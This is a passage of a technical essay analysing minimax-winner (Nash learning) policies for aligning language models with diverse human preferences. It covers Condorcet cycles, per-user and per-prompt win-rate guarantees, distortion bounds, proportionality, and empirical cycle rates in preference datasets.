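The third premise is the theorem, with a tie counted as half a preference. The others are open to dispute.

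Expected values can matter even to a user who sees only one response. Suppose all that counts is whether the user prefers that response to the alternative, so the result is a win, a loss or a tie. Apart from ties, the expected result is then the chance of winning, and even a very cautious person wants a higher chance of winning. This weakens the usual objection that expected values matter only in the long run. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, by Brandl and colleagues, raises that objection for voting. If a group seldom votes, the law of large numbers does not apply, and cautious voters may prefer a certain outcome to a lottery with a better expectation. But caution becomes relevant only when some losses are worse than others, which this assumption excludes.

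The argument therefore depends heavily on the first premise, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Zeckhauser (1969), in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, described a compromise option that wins every majority vote although nearly everyone finds it barely better than their last choice. Suppose 49% of people rank three responses L, M, R, another 49% rank them R, M, L, and 2% put M first. M beats each of the others by 51 to 49, so the minimax winner always gives M. If the two large groups find M only marginally better than their worst response, 98% of people would rather toss a coin between L and R. But the coin toss wins only 49% of its comparisons with M, so the win rate still favours M.

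Comparing lotteries by win rate can also give a person circular preferences, even if they rank the individual responses consistently. Hoang (2017), in *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System*, studies voters who prefer one lottery to another if it is more likely to produce the option they like better. Hoang considers such voters risk-neutral and concedes that real ones may be more cautious. Suppose such a voter scores nine responses from 1 to 9, and three lotteries each draw with equal chances from three of them: those scored 2, 4 and 9; those scored 1, 6 and 8; and those scored 3, 5 and 7. The first lottery beats the second with probability 5/9, the second beats the third with the same probability, and so does the third against the first. The voter therefore has no favourite among the lotteries.

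The single draw matters most for the fifth premise. A natural objection is that the user receives one response, not a lottery over responses. Before the draw, the 30% chance of C and the 20% chance of B could count in the policy's favour, but they don't help a user who has received A. If that user asks why they did not get C, which 60% of people prefer, the developer can only point to responses the policy might have given.

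One reply is that the developer should commit to the draw, because a developer who replaces unpopular draws no longer has a minimax winner. Suppose the developer replaces each draw with the response that beats it, so that A becomes C, B becomes A, and C becomes B. On average, 65.5% of people approve of the change. But the revised policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and wins only 40.5% of its comparisons with a competitor who always gives B. Revising again doesn't help. After three rounds, each approved by at least 65% of people on average, every response is back where it started. This is a strong reason for the developer to leave the draw alone, at least if the developer cares about competitors who commit in advance. It also gives a user who sees A a reason to accept the practice of not revising, but it doesn't make A any better for that user.

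Another reply is that the guarantee still applies when nobody involved knows what was drawn. It covers, for example, a rival assistant that answers the same prompt without seeing the first assistant's response, but only if the person assessing the response doesn't know the draw either. Someone who knows that the policy has drawn A and that the rival always gives C should expect 60% of people to prefer the rival's response, even though the rival saw nothing.

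Many users may be in this position, since they read a response without knowing that it belongs to a cycle or how other people would vote. Until they learn either, they can reasonably expect a randomly chosen person to prefer it to the rival's response at least half the time. But users mostly want to know whether they prefer it themselves, and they can find that out by reading both responses.

Neither reply fully repairs the argument. The argument gives a developer a fairly good reason to adopt the policy before the draw, provided that the strength of people's preferences does not matter much and that competitors cannot see the draw. It gives a user who already has the response and can see a better one much less reason to accept that response.

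### The debate over one-off elections

Political theorists had a version of this dispute long before language models, because an election is a single draw with high stakes. Rivest and Shen quote the economist Roger Myerson's objection that randomising makes the outcome depend on something other than the voters' preferences. Myerson cited the political scientist William Riker, who held that such an outcome could not be a pure expression of the voters' will.

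Rivest and Shen answer that Myerson and Riker "have it backwards". They argue that for any deterministic voting system, there is another system whose outcomes voters prefer on average, but that no system beats the lottery in this way. They want to randomise only when there is no Condorcet winner, which they call a generalised tie, and they point out that officials already settle ordinary ties by chance. In 2009 two candidates for a council seat in Cave Creek, Arizona, drew cards, and a coin toss decided who became mayor of Wendell, Idaho. Rivest and Shen recommend the lottery but admit that voters may find the reasoning confusing and that the result may be hard to audit.

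This answer does not quite meet the objection. Rivest and Shen judge a voting system by how its outcomes compare on average, whereas Riker's complaint is about the one outcome that the voters get. If the lottery in the running example elected C, 75% of voters would prefer B, and C would have won because of a random number. The precedents are also weaker than they look, because in an exact tie between two candidates neither has a majority against them, while in a cycle every possible winner does. Still, any deterministic rule would also elect someone whom a majority would replace, and that choice would need its own justification.

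Felsenthal and Machover discussed using such lotteries in political elections in a 1992 article on whether Condorcet's voting procedure should be implemented. Hoang and Brandl and colleagues both class Felsenthal and Machover's "game-theory method" as C1, meaning that it ignores the size of majorities, so a judgment on it does not carry over directly to the minimax winner. With the 48%, 3% and 49% split, the game-theory method would elect B one time in three, although 97% of voters prefer A to B. Hoang still recommends the C1 lottery for practical use, mainly because voters have no incentive to misreport their preferences when a Condorcet winner exists.

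In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl and colleagues are more cautious about single elections. They expect many people would regard a lottery for the American presidency as a failure of democracy. They see a better case for lotteries when a small group votes repeatedly, for example on where to have lunch, or when software picks the next song for a group of listeners. They add that political elections would seldom need randomisation, because they usually have a Condorcet winner. In one set of simulations with 15 voters, however, the share of elections with a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three options to 59% with fifty.

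A chatbot resembles the lunch vote more than the presidential election, because the stakes of one response are usually low and the model answers repeatedly. Unlike either vote, which imposes one outcome on the whole group, a chatbot can make a separate draw for each user, so an unlucky draw affects only the person who receives it.

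## One user and the whole population of users

Separate draws spread bad luck across users, but they don't spread it evenly. The one-half guarantee averages over the person judging as well as over the draw, so users with different rankings face different odds from the same policy. To find those odds, fix the user's type and keep the draw random. In the running example, the minimax winner has these win rates against three competitors that each always give one response:

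| Competitor | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (35%) | Type 3 (25%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 25% | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| Always B | 60% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Always C | 85% | 35% | 15% | 50% |

Against the competitor that always gives B, the policy can't win with type 2 users, because they rank B first. It ties when it draws B, which has probability 0.2, and a tie counts as half a win, so its win rate with them is 10%. Type 3 users rank B last, so the policy wins when it draws A or C and ties when it draws B, for a win rate of 90%. The average over all users is 0.40 × 60% + 0.35 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 50%. The other two rows also average 50%, although none of the nine figures for a single type is 50%.

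The lowest figure in each column is the win rate against that type's favourite response. Nothing beats a user's favourite, so the policy's win rate against it is half the probability of drawing it. A policy can therefore guarantee a particular user one half only by always giving that user's favourite, which it can't do for users with different favourites. With three different favourites, the type with the weakest guarantee gets at most one sixth, because the three probabilities sum to at most one. Giving each favourite a third of the time reaches that limit. The minimax winner guarantees the three types 25%, 10% and 15%.

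The odds can be even worse when there is no cycle. If 51% of users prefer the first of two responses, the minimax winner always gives that one. The other 49% never get the response they prefer, so for them the winner loses every comparison against a competitor that always gives the second.

### A guarantee for each user who takes part

Each user does have one guarantee individually. Judged by that user's preferences, the policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the policy that developers would have trained without that user's feedback. The same holds for groups. If p is the minimax winner for the whole population and p′ is the minimax winner after some group withdraws, then p wins at least half of its comparisons with p′ among the members of that group. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer prove this for groups of any size in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*.

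Because p is a minimax winner over the whole population, it at least ties with p′ there. Among the people who stay, p′ is a minimax winner, so it at least ties with p. If the people who leave also favoured p′, then p′ would beat p over the whole population, which is impossible.

In the running example, if type 2 withdrew, the policy would always give A, because all the remaining users prefer A to B, and users making up 40 of the remaining 65 percentage points prefer A to C. The first row of the table shows that type 2 users prefer what they get by taking part 75% of the time. If type 3 withdrew, the policy would also always give A, and type 3 users prefer what they get by taking part 55% of the time. If type 1 withdrew, the policy would always give B, and the corresponding figure for type 1 users is 60%.

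This is an advantage of randomising, because Moulin proved in 1988 that under any deterministic rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, voters can sometimes do better by not voting. But the guarantee covers only one competitor, and a user may gain nothing from it. In the 51–49 case, the minority's feedback changes nothing, so p and p′ are identical and tie. The guarantee also doesn't help a user whose preferences no annotator shares.

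### Diversity and proportionality

Several papers make the larger claim, on behalf of users with unusual preferences, that the minimax winner respects the diversity of a population. Munos and colleagues base their claim on an example of three groups, each with one firm preference. Group 1 prefers response Y to X, group 2 prefers X to Z, and group 3 prefers Z to Y. When the groups are nearly equal in size, the equilibrium gives each response a probability close to one third. Munos and colleagues consider this more aligned with human diversity than a reward-trained policy's single response.

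The comparison is fair, but the probabilities are nearly equal only because the groups are nearly equal in size. Under the formula, the probability of Z equals the share of group 1, the only group with no opinion about Z. If group 1 were 10% of the population and the other two groups were 45% each, the policy would give Y, group 1's choice, 45% of the time and Z, the choice of one of the larger groups, only 10% of the time.

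*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) argues from an even more symmetrical case, in which three raters each put a different option first, second and third. The equilibrium gives each option one third, while any single choice would favour one rater arbitrarily. That is true, but almost any reasonable lottery would treat three interchangeable options equally. A useful test needs groups of different sizes, as in the running example:

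| User type | Share of users | Chance of first choice | Chance of last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Type 2 | 35% | 20% | 50% |
| Type 3 | 25% | 30% | 20% |

Type 2 is larger than type 3, but its members get their favourite less often and their last choice far more often. B's 20% comes from C's 20-point lead over A. Only type 1 prefers A to C, so this lead depends on the size of type 1 rather than on how many people rank B first.

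Type 2 users can even be worse off when their share of the population grows. If 5% of the population switched from type 3 to type 2, the shares of the three types would be 40%, 40% and 20%. The probability of B would stay at 20%, but the probability of A, type 2's last choice, would rise from 50% to 60%, because the switch enlarges B's lead over C.

By the same arithmetic, type 2 users have a reason to lie. If type 2 users amounting to 5% of the population claimed to be type 3, A would fall to 40% and C would rise to 40%, with B unchanged. They prefer C to A, so they would gain regardless of how strong their preferences are. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, give an example with five voters and the same three rankings, in which one voter lies and shifts 40 percentage points of probability from A to C. They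 also prove that every rule that always picks a Condorcet winner gives some voter a reason to lie when there are at least four options and an odd number of voters, five or more.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, claim that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences without an added penalty. By their theorem, the equilibrium mixes responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner, provided no two responses tie exactly. They also note that a mixed equilibrium must include at least three responses. How often there is no Condorcet winner depends on the prompts.

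The theorem is correct, but it concerns only whether the policy gives several responses, and a mixed equilibrium can still leave out the one a minority prefers. Liu and colleagues construct a cycle of four responses in which the equilibrium gives three of them with probability one third each and never gives the fourth. The example from the discussion of the Simpson–Kramer rule is harsher, because 49% of people rank response D first and the minimax winner mixes only A, B and C.

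Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) formalize this complaint in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. They divide each response's probability by the share of people who rank it first. A rule is proportional to degree α if this ratio never falls below α, a positive number that may depend on the population. In the running example, the minimax winner's ratios are 1.25 for A, 0.57 for B and 1.2 for C. In the 51–49 case, its ratio for the minority's response is zero, so it fails the condition for every α. Random dictatorship draws each favourite with probability equal to its share of supporters, so its ratio is always one.

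Random dictatorship is hard to apply because pairwise comparisons do not always show who ranks what first. Suppose half the population ranks A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half ranks B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. The comparison data are identical, but the favourites are A and C in the first population and B and C in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which group sizes are consistent with the data and build a policy from those.

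In the running example, the pairwise preferences determine exactly what share of people rank each response first. Everyone who ranks A first prefers A to C, and only 40% of people do, so at most 40% rank A first. Similarly, at most 35% rank B first, because only 35% prefer B to A, and at most 25% rank C first, because only 25% prefer C to B. These limits add up to 100%, so each must be the true share. A developer with the same data could choose either the proportional policy or the minimax winner.

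A randomly chosen user gets their favourite 34.5% of the time under either policy, so proportionality isn't obviously the better choice. The two rates are equal for any group sizes that produce a cycle among these three rankings. The policies differ in which users are more likely to get their favourite. Brandt and colleagues also show that random dictatorship can be wasteful. If three of five voters rank A first, one ranks B > A > C and one ranks C > A > B, random dictatorship gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. Always giving A would be better for the first three voters, and the other two would be as likely to gain as to lose.

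Whether those two voters would be indifferent depends on how strong their preferences are. If the fourth voter loves B and finds A hardly better than C, that voter would want to keep a 20% chance of B.

### How much users care

All the win rates so far count weak and strong preferences equally. This amounts to assuming that people, like Hoang's voters, prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give the better response. Economists call this rule *pairwise comparison*. Brandt and colleagues interpret it as avoiding regret, since a user who follows it picks the policy less likely to leave them wishing they had the other policy's response.

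The standard alternative is expected utility, where a user assigns each response a number and prefers the policy with the higher average. Suppose a type 1 user values A at 1, C at 0 and B at some number v in between. The minimax winner gives this user an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.2v, while a policy that always gives B yields v. If B is nearly as good as A, with v = 0.9, the minimax winner yields 0.68 and always giving B yields 0.90, so the user should want B every time. The same user prefers the minimax winner under pairwise comparison, because it gives the better response 60% of the time regardless of v. The two standards favor different policies when v is above 0.625.

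Whether randomising makes sense also depends on the choice of standard. Brandl and colleagues show that if every user ranks lotteries by pairwise comparison and each user's gain or loss counts equally, the minimax winner maximises total welfare, meaning that no other policy is better in total. If users instead rank lotteries by expected utility, some single response always maximises the total, so a developer who knew the utilities would not need to randomise.

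Developers see users' choices but not their utilities. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much utility can be lost as a result. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that the user picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. With a larger β, choices follow utilities more reliably. At β = 5, a user who gets 0.2 more utility from x picks it 73% of the time, and one who gets a full point more picks it 99% of the time.

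The *distortion* of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case over populations. For the minimax winner, Gölz and colleagues prove that it equals

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

This can also be written as (1/2 + o(1))β, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as β grows. At β = 5 the distortion is 2.53, so the minimax winner achieves at least 39% of the best possible average utility.

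The proof applies the one-half guarantee to one well-chosen competitor, the policy q with the highest average utility. Write U(p) and U(q) for the average utilities of the minimax winner and of q. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope in the utility gap is β/4, and flattens as the gap grows to 1. This gives an upper limit on how far the win rate can exceed one half:

W(p, q) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) U(p) − (σ(β) − 1/2) U(q).

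The left-hand side is at least zero because p is a minimax winner. The right-hand side must therefore be at least zero, so U(q)/U(p) is at most (β/4) / (σ(β) − 1/2). At β = 5 this is 1.25 / 0.493, or 2.53.

No method can improve on this figure if each person provides a single comparison and there are many possible responses. In the worst case, a few people have much stronger preferences than the rest. Suppose 2.5% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.5% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. At β = 5, every pair of responses then splits almost evenly, because the small group's near-certain choices balance the large group's near-random ones. The special response has an average utility of about 0.025, against 0.0098 for any other, but it can't be identified from the comparison data.

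The minimax winner has much lower distortion than reward-model training, whose distortion is at least about β when β is large. If the policy must also stay close to the original model, reward-model training's distortion can grow exponentially in β, while the minimax winner keeps the same bound. Halpern and colleagues regard this as a precise sense in which maximal lotteries are optimal.

The bound weakens as people's choices become more consistent, because perfectly consistent choices give no information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. Users in the running example always choose the response they rank higher, which corresponds to an infinite β, so the formula gives no bound. Suppose type 2 users value B at 1 and all other utilities are close to 0. Always giving B yields an average utility of about 0.35. The minimax winner gives B a fifth of the time and yields about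 0.07, which is a distortion of 5. The distortion can't be higher in this example, because the policy gives every response at least a fifth of the time.

Distortion is also an average over users, so a policy can have a perfect score and still treat users very unequally. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use the population in which half the users rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Everyone values their first choice at 1, B at 0.5 and their last choice at 0. Each response has an average utility of 0.5, so every policy has a distortion of exactly 1. But always giving A leaves half the users with a utility of 0, while always giving B leaves everyone with 0.5. Every policy is also a minimax winner here, so the one-half guarantee gives no reason to prefer B.

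Zhong and colleagues propose recording which party each comparison came from, learning a separate reward model for each party, and then maximising either the product of the parties' utilities or the utility of the worst-off party. For preferences that no reward model can represent, they compute a minimax winner that gives every party equal weight. If each type in the running example counted as one party, this would give A, B and C one third each. They acknowledge that equal weighting is a normative choice. In the example, it would give the 25% of users in type 3 as much weight as the 40% in type 1.

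### Independent and shared draws

Suppose that 10,000 users, chosen at random from the population, send the same prompt, and we measure the share who prefer their response to the competitor's, counting each tie as half. On average this share is 50%. How close it comes to 50% in any one trial depends on whether each user gets a fresh draw.

If each user's response is drawn independently, the average result over many users will be very close to its expected value. One user's result is 1, 0.5 or 0, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5. For the average of 10,000 independent results, the standard deviation is at most 0.5 divided by 100, or half a percentage point. Against a competitor that always gives C, it is 0.42 points, so the average will fall between 49% and 51% about 98% of the time.

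With one shared draw, everyone gets the same response. If it is A, 40% of users prefer it to C, and if it is B, 75% do. If it is C, everyone ties. The average over the draw is still 50%, but the standard deviation is about 13 points, and adding more users doesn't reduce it.

| Competitor | Share if all get A | Share if all get B | Share if all get C | Standard deviation, shared draw | Standard deviation, 10,000 independent draws |
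|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 35% | 60% | 8.7 points | 0.35 points |
| Always B | 65% | 50% | 25% | 17.3 points | 0.45 points |
| Always C | 40% | 75% | 50% | 13.2 points | 0.42 points |

Against C, one draw shared by a million users leaves as much variation as independent draws for ten users.

A chat service could end up with shared draws without intending to. To save computation, it might store its answer to a common prompt and reuse it. Or it might start its random number generator from the same seed for every request, so that the same prompt gets the same response if nothing else changes. Partial sharing has intermediate effects. If the service used 100 stored answers in turn, each seen by the same number of users, the standard deviation against C would fall to 1.3 points. Reducing it to half a point would take about 700 answers.

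A type 2 user has a 50% chance of getting A, their last choice, whether the service makes a separate draw for each user or one draw shared by everyone. A single user therefore has no reason to prefer either arrangement. The arrangements differ in how many users get A at the same time. Among 3,500 type 2 users, a shared draw gives A to all of them or none, while independent draws give it to about 1,750, rarely more than 60 above or below that.

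An election always has a shared draw, so its result can approach the average only over a long series of elections. A chat service with independent draws approaches the average within a day's traffic. For the developer, the 50% is therefore a reliable forecast of the share of users who will prefer the service's response to a given rival's, provided that the users resemble the annotators. It remains a poor forecast for a type 2 user, because the policy wins only 10% of type 2 users' comparisons against a competitor that always gives B. Averaging independent draws over more users reduces the variation due to luck but does not change that 10%.

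### Serving different users differently

A service that can give each user a different response doesn't have to draw one at random. If it knew each user's type, it could give type 1 users A, type 2 users B and type 3 users C. Everyone would then get their favourite, which no election could achieve.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, develop this idea for services with user accounts, which can see a person's settings, custom instructions and stored memories. They point out that the welfare guarantee of Nash learning does not extend to subgroups of users, and they set out to provide one that does. If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning on each group separately. But groups usually overlap. One person may be a student, a programmer and a French speaker, but can receive only one distribution over responses.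 Training a separate policy for every combination of K groups could require up to 2^K policies, each with little data.

Their method trains one policy that takes all of a user's group memberships into account, using one comparison per person. Within every group, any fixed policy wins at most slightly more than half of its comparisons against it, and the margin above half shrinks as the sample from that group grows. The distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues also holds for each group separately, and distortion is close to 1 in a group whose members nearly all share a favourite. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person and measuring utility with ratings held back from training. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

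The new guarantee is still an average over the members of each group. Its value depends on how informative group membership is about preferences, and Brodkey and colleagues prove that the original worst-case bound cannot be improved when membership gives no information about them. In the running example, a service might know only its users' languages, and the three types might occur in the same proportions in every language group as in the whole population. The best it could guarantee each group would then be the same mixture of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so a type 2 user would face the same odds as before.

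## Guarantees for each prompt and guarantees on average over prompts

A chat service receives many different prompts, and the one-half guarantee may average over those as well as over users. Write ρ(x) for the share of traffic that consists of prompt x, and W_x(p, q) for the win rate of policy p against q at that prompt. Huang and colleagues, like most papers on Nash learning, aim for the policy with the best worst-case value of

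W(p, q) = Σ ρ(x) W_x(p, q).

A policy whose win rate averages one half over prompts can still do badly on some of them. Whether a minimax winner can do badly on some prompts depends on how freely policies may vary from prompt to prompt.

### When the half holds at every prompt

If policies may use any distribution at any prompt, a policy p that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against every competitor also wins at least half at each prompt that ever occurs. Suppose instead that at one prompt, which makes up 1% of the traffic, 55% of people preferred some response to what p gives. A competitor could give that response at this prompt and copy p everywhere else. It would tie with p at all the other prompts, so p's average against it would be 0.99 × 50% + 0.01 × 45% = 49.95%, which is below the guaranteed half. Halpern and colleagues accordingly describe the goal of Nash learning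 without a penalty as a separate maximal lottery for each prompt.

A guarantee at every prompt still holds when people ask different things. If users switch from recipes to tax questions, the policy's average win rate is still at least one half, because its win rate is at least one half at every prompt.

The argument is weaker for approximate winners. If p is only known to win at least 49% on average against every competitor, its win rate could be zero on a prompt that makes up 2% of the traffic, since 0.98 × 50% + 0.02 × 0% = 49%. Training to a small average error therefore guarantees very little for rare prompts.

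### Policies from a restricted class

The competitor in this argument changes its behaviour at only one prompt. If the available policies can't do that, only the average over prompts is guaranteed. Suppose a developer can set a model to give short answers or long ones, but must use the same setting for every prompt. Of two equally common prompts, 70% of people prefer the short answer at the first and 70% prefer the long answer at the second. The short-answer policy then wins 70% of comparisons with the long-answer policy at the first prompt and 30% at the second. Its average is 50%, so it is a minimax winner among the available policies, even though most people who send the second prompt would prefer the long answer.

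A policy outside the class could give the short answer to the first prompt and the long one to the second. It would tie with the always-short policy on the first prompt and beat it 70% of the time on the second, for an average win rate of 60%. Changes in traffic could also hurt the always-short policy. If the second prompt grew to three quarters of the total, the policy's win rate against the always-long policy would fall to 40%.

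Dudík and colleagues define their contextual von Neumann winner for this setting. A context is whatever the learner can observe before acting, such as a description of a web user, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each context. The learner must choose from a given set of policies, such as all decision trees of some form. Dudík and colleagues treat each policy as a single option and compute how often it beats each other policy, averaged over contexts. The winner is a lottery over policies that beats or ties every policy in the set. The guarantee therefore holds only on average over contexts, and only against policies in the same set.

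Language models fall between the two cases. A model can respond differently to each prompt, but the same parameters produce all its responses, so training on one prompt can change what it does at another. The larger the model, the more plausible it is to assume that its policy can be set independently at each training prompt. The argument about a competitor who deviates at one prompt gives no guarantee at prompts the model never saw in training.

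Averaging over prompts can also create a cycle even when no single prompt has one. Suppose a company owns three assistants, A, B and C, and must send every prompt to the same assistant or to a random one. All users agree on how to rank the three responses to any given prompt, but the ranking depends on the prompt. On 40% of prompts it is A, B, C, on 35% it is B, C, A, and on 25% it is C, A, B. This is the running example with types of prompt in place of types of user, so the assistants form the same cycle, and the minimax winner is again the lottery that picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

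On the 35% of prompts where B is best, this lottery wins only 10% of its comparisons with B. A service that could choose an assistant for each prompt would not need a lottery, because it could always send the prompt to the assistant with the best response. This service would win about 83% of its comparisons with the lottery. Khalaf and colleagues' lottery over whole models raises the same issue, because a guarantee for a choice among models does not extend to each prompt the chosen model answers.

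### One draw for everything or one at each prompt

A developer using a lottery over policies could draw one policy at launch and use it for every prompt, or draw again each time a prompt arrives. For each prompt, the expected win rate is the same under both methods, because any given policy is as likely to answer that prompt under one as under the other.

The spread of the win rate depends on how often the developer randomizes. Suppose that against a certain competitor, one policy wins 80% of comparisons at every prompt and another wins 20% at every prompt, and the developer picks between them with a fair coin. If the developer tosses the coin at each prompt, the share of wins over 10,000 prompts has a standard deviation of half a percentage point around 50%. If the developer tosses it only once, at launch, the share will be close to 80% or close to 20%, and the standard deviation is 30 points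 however many prompts follow. A user who sends 20 prompts can expect to prefer about ten of the responses in the first case, and either about sixteen or about four in the second, depending on the launch toss.

If the policy is drawn only once, a rival who sees a few responses may also work out which policy is running. With the three assistants, a rival who knows the draw could win 65.5% of comparisons on average. Fresh draws prevent this, because the next draw is independent of past responses.

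Swamy and colleagues use fresh draws implicitly. They define the minimax winner as a lottery p over policies, then replace it with a single policy that gives each response y the probability

p̃(y) = Σ p(π) π(y),

where the sum runs over the policies π in the lottery. If one policy gives a response with probability 0.9 and another gives it with probability 0.1, an equal mixture gives it with probability 0.5. Sampling from p̃ has the same effect as drawing a policy and then a response every time. The expected win rate doesn't change, but the 30-point spread disappears from long-run results.

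This step requires a convex class of policies, meaning that any weighted average of two policies in the class is also in it. A class that contains only "always short" and "always long" is not convex, since it lacks a policy that gives each answer half the time. Adding all mixtures of the two makes the class convex but does not produce a guarantee at each prompt. Every policy in the larger class still uses the same odds at both prompts, so none can favour short answers at one and long answers at the other. An equal mixture wins 60% of comparisons with "always long" at the first prompt and 40% at the second.

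Averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not in general average their probabilities of whole responses, and neither does averaging their next-word probabilities. If one policy always writes "Dear Sir" and another always writes "Hi there", an equal average of their probabilities for each word could produce "Dear there" a quarter of the time. An exact mixture must reweight the policies after each word according to how likely each was to have written the text so far, so after "Dear" all the weight goes to the first policy. The simplest correct method is to keep both policies and draw one at random for each response.

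### Which prompts get a mixture

When a policy is free at every prompt, the draw adds variation only at prompts without a Condorcet winner. At the others, a competitor may still do better at one prompt than at another, but only because people's preferences differ between prompts. (With a penalty for leaving the original model, a deployed model will vary more than this.)

Suppose a service stores one sampled response for each of 1,000 equally common prompts. Of these prompts, 100 resemble the running example and the other 900 have a Condorcet winner. Against a competitor that gives C at each of the 100, the random draw gives the result at any one of them a standard deviation of 13 points. The overall average has a standard deviation of only 0.13 points from these draws, because they are independent and affect a tenth of the traffic.

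Counting cycles overstates how many prompts get a mixture. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time, so the minimax winner always gives the fourth. They also prove that if there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. The share of prompts with a cycle is therefore an upper limit on the share with a mixture. If five people each rank four responses at random, a cycle occurs 21% of the time, but a Condorcet winner is missing only about 14% of the time.

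### Theory and simulation

Liu and colleagues also prove that Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses grows. They assume that a fixed number m of labelers, at least three, independently rank all n responses. In their *Luce model*, every response has a positive weight. A labeler picks a first choice with probabilities proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. Equal weights make every ranking equally likely. The weights must lie between two positive limits that stay fixed as n grows.

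Under these assumptions, the probability that at least one cycle exists approaches one exponentially fast as n grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls to zero roughly as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m rounded up. This rate is 1/√n for three labelers and 1/n for any even number of labelers. The result holds even if a minority of the labelers have arbitrary rankings. Liu and colleagues conclude that Nash learning will usually produce a mixture.

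The conclusion depends on there being few labelers. In the Luce model, the chance that a labeler ranks response i above response j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ is the weight of response i. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores equal to the logarithms of the weights. The whole population the labelers come from therefore has no cycle, and if one response has the highest weight, it is the Condorcet winner.

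For example, suppose one response has weight 9 and 999 others have weight 1. In the population, 90% prefer the first response to any given alternative. But in a panel of three labelers, each alternative has a 2.8% chance of winning at least two of the three votes against the first response, so on average 28 alternatives beat the population's favourite. The theorem describes what happens when a developer treats the majority votes of a few people over a huge set of responses as the population's preferences. It gives little reason to expect that a large population lacks a Condorcet winner.

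The explicit bound is also very loose. With three labelers and equal weights, it drops below one only at around 10³⁰ responses. Simulations by Liu and colleagues nevertheless follow the predicted rate with far fewer responses. Although language models can produce far more than 10³⁰ texts, nobody ranks all of them.

Cycles are uncommon with only three responses. Liu and colleagues sampled random proportions for the six possible rankings and found a cycle in about 6% of cases.

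Brandl and colleagues provide the best figures for moderate numbers of options, from simulations in their comparison of maximal lotteries. They drew 100,000 electorates for each setting, with every way of dividing voters among the possible rankings equally likely. The table gives the share of electorates in which the lottery did not randomise.

| Options | 5 voters | 51 voters | 501 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
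| 5 | 80.3% | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| 11 | 57.7% | 49.1% | 48.3% |
| 21 | 41.7% | 31.8% | 30.9% |

The number of options matters much more than the number of voters once there are a few dozen voters. When the lottery randomised, it usually did so over few options. With 21 options and 501 voters, the minimax winner's support contained three options in 48% of electorates, five in 18% and seven or more in 3%. The average was 2.87, including electorates where the support contained only one option.

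Brandl and colleagues regard these figures as upper limits on randomisation, because no option is better than another in such models, which therefore underestimate how often real electorates have a Condorcet winner. Gehrlein and Lepelley, whom they cite, reviewed 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009 and concluded that cycles can occur but are probably not widespread. Most of those studies concern elections, where the options are few and often familiar. Responses to an open-ended prompt may be more numerous and closer in quality, which would make cycles more likely.

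### Cycles in human populations

Few datasets can show a majority cycle at a single prompt, because several people must compare the same responses. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) provides such data for graphic design. For each prompt, five professional designers compared images from four AI models. There were nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each. The majority preferences contained a cycle on 84 of the 720 prompts, or just under 12%, and the rate ranged from 6% to 15% across criteria.

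For comparison, Zhu and colleagues took random samples of four items and five people from older datasets. Cycles appeared in 6% of samples for photo-style AI images, 11% for sushi and 15% for films. Random rankings would produce cycles in 21% of samples, as mentioned above. Disagreement over taste therefore produces cycles, but less often than random ranking would.

A panel of five is too small to show what a larger population prefers. The panel split three to two in 47% of the designers' pairwise comparisons, so the majority would have reversed if one person in it had changed their mind. Some of the cycles must be due to who happened to be on the panel, and other panels might have produced cycles where this one produced none. The data are also about images, so they are only a rough guide to written responses.

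The low rates are compatible with a deep division of the designers into two factions, although Zhu and colleagues argue that the rates rule out factions and indicate a weak shared ranking with individual noise. Two factions with opposite rankings produce no cycle, because the larger one wins every vote. A cycle requires at least three different rankings, as in the running example.

Evidence about text comes mostly from votes on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), where visitors typically write the prompt themselves. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether any set of scores could explain the votes. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The test splits the log-odds of each pair's votes into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they can't, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The cyclic part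 made up 4.2% of the total sum of squares, against an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone. Sampling noise would produce a cyclic part that large less than 1% of the time. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each model, that probability rose to about 6%.

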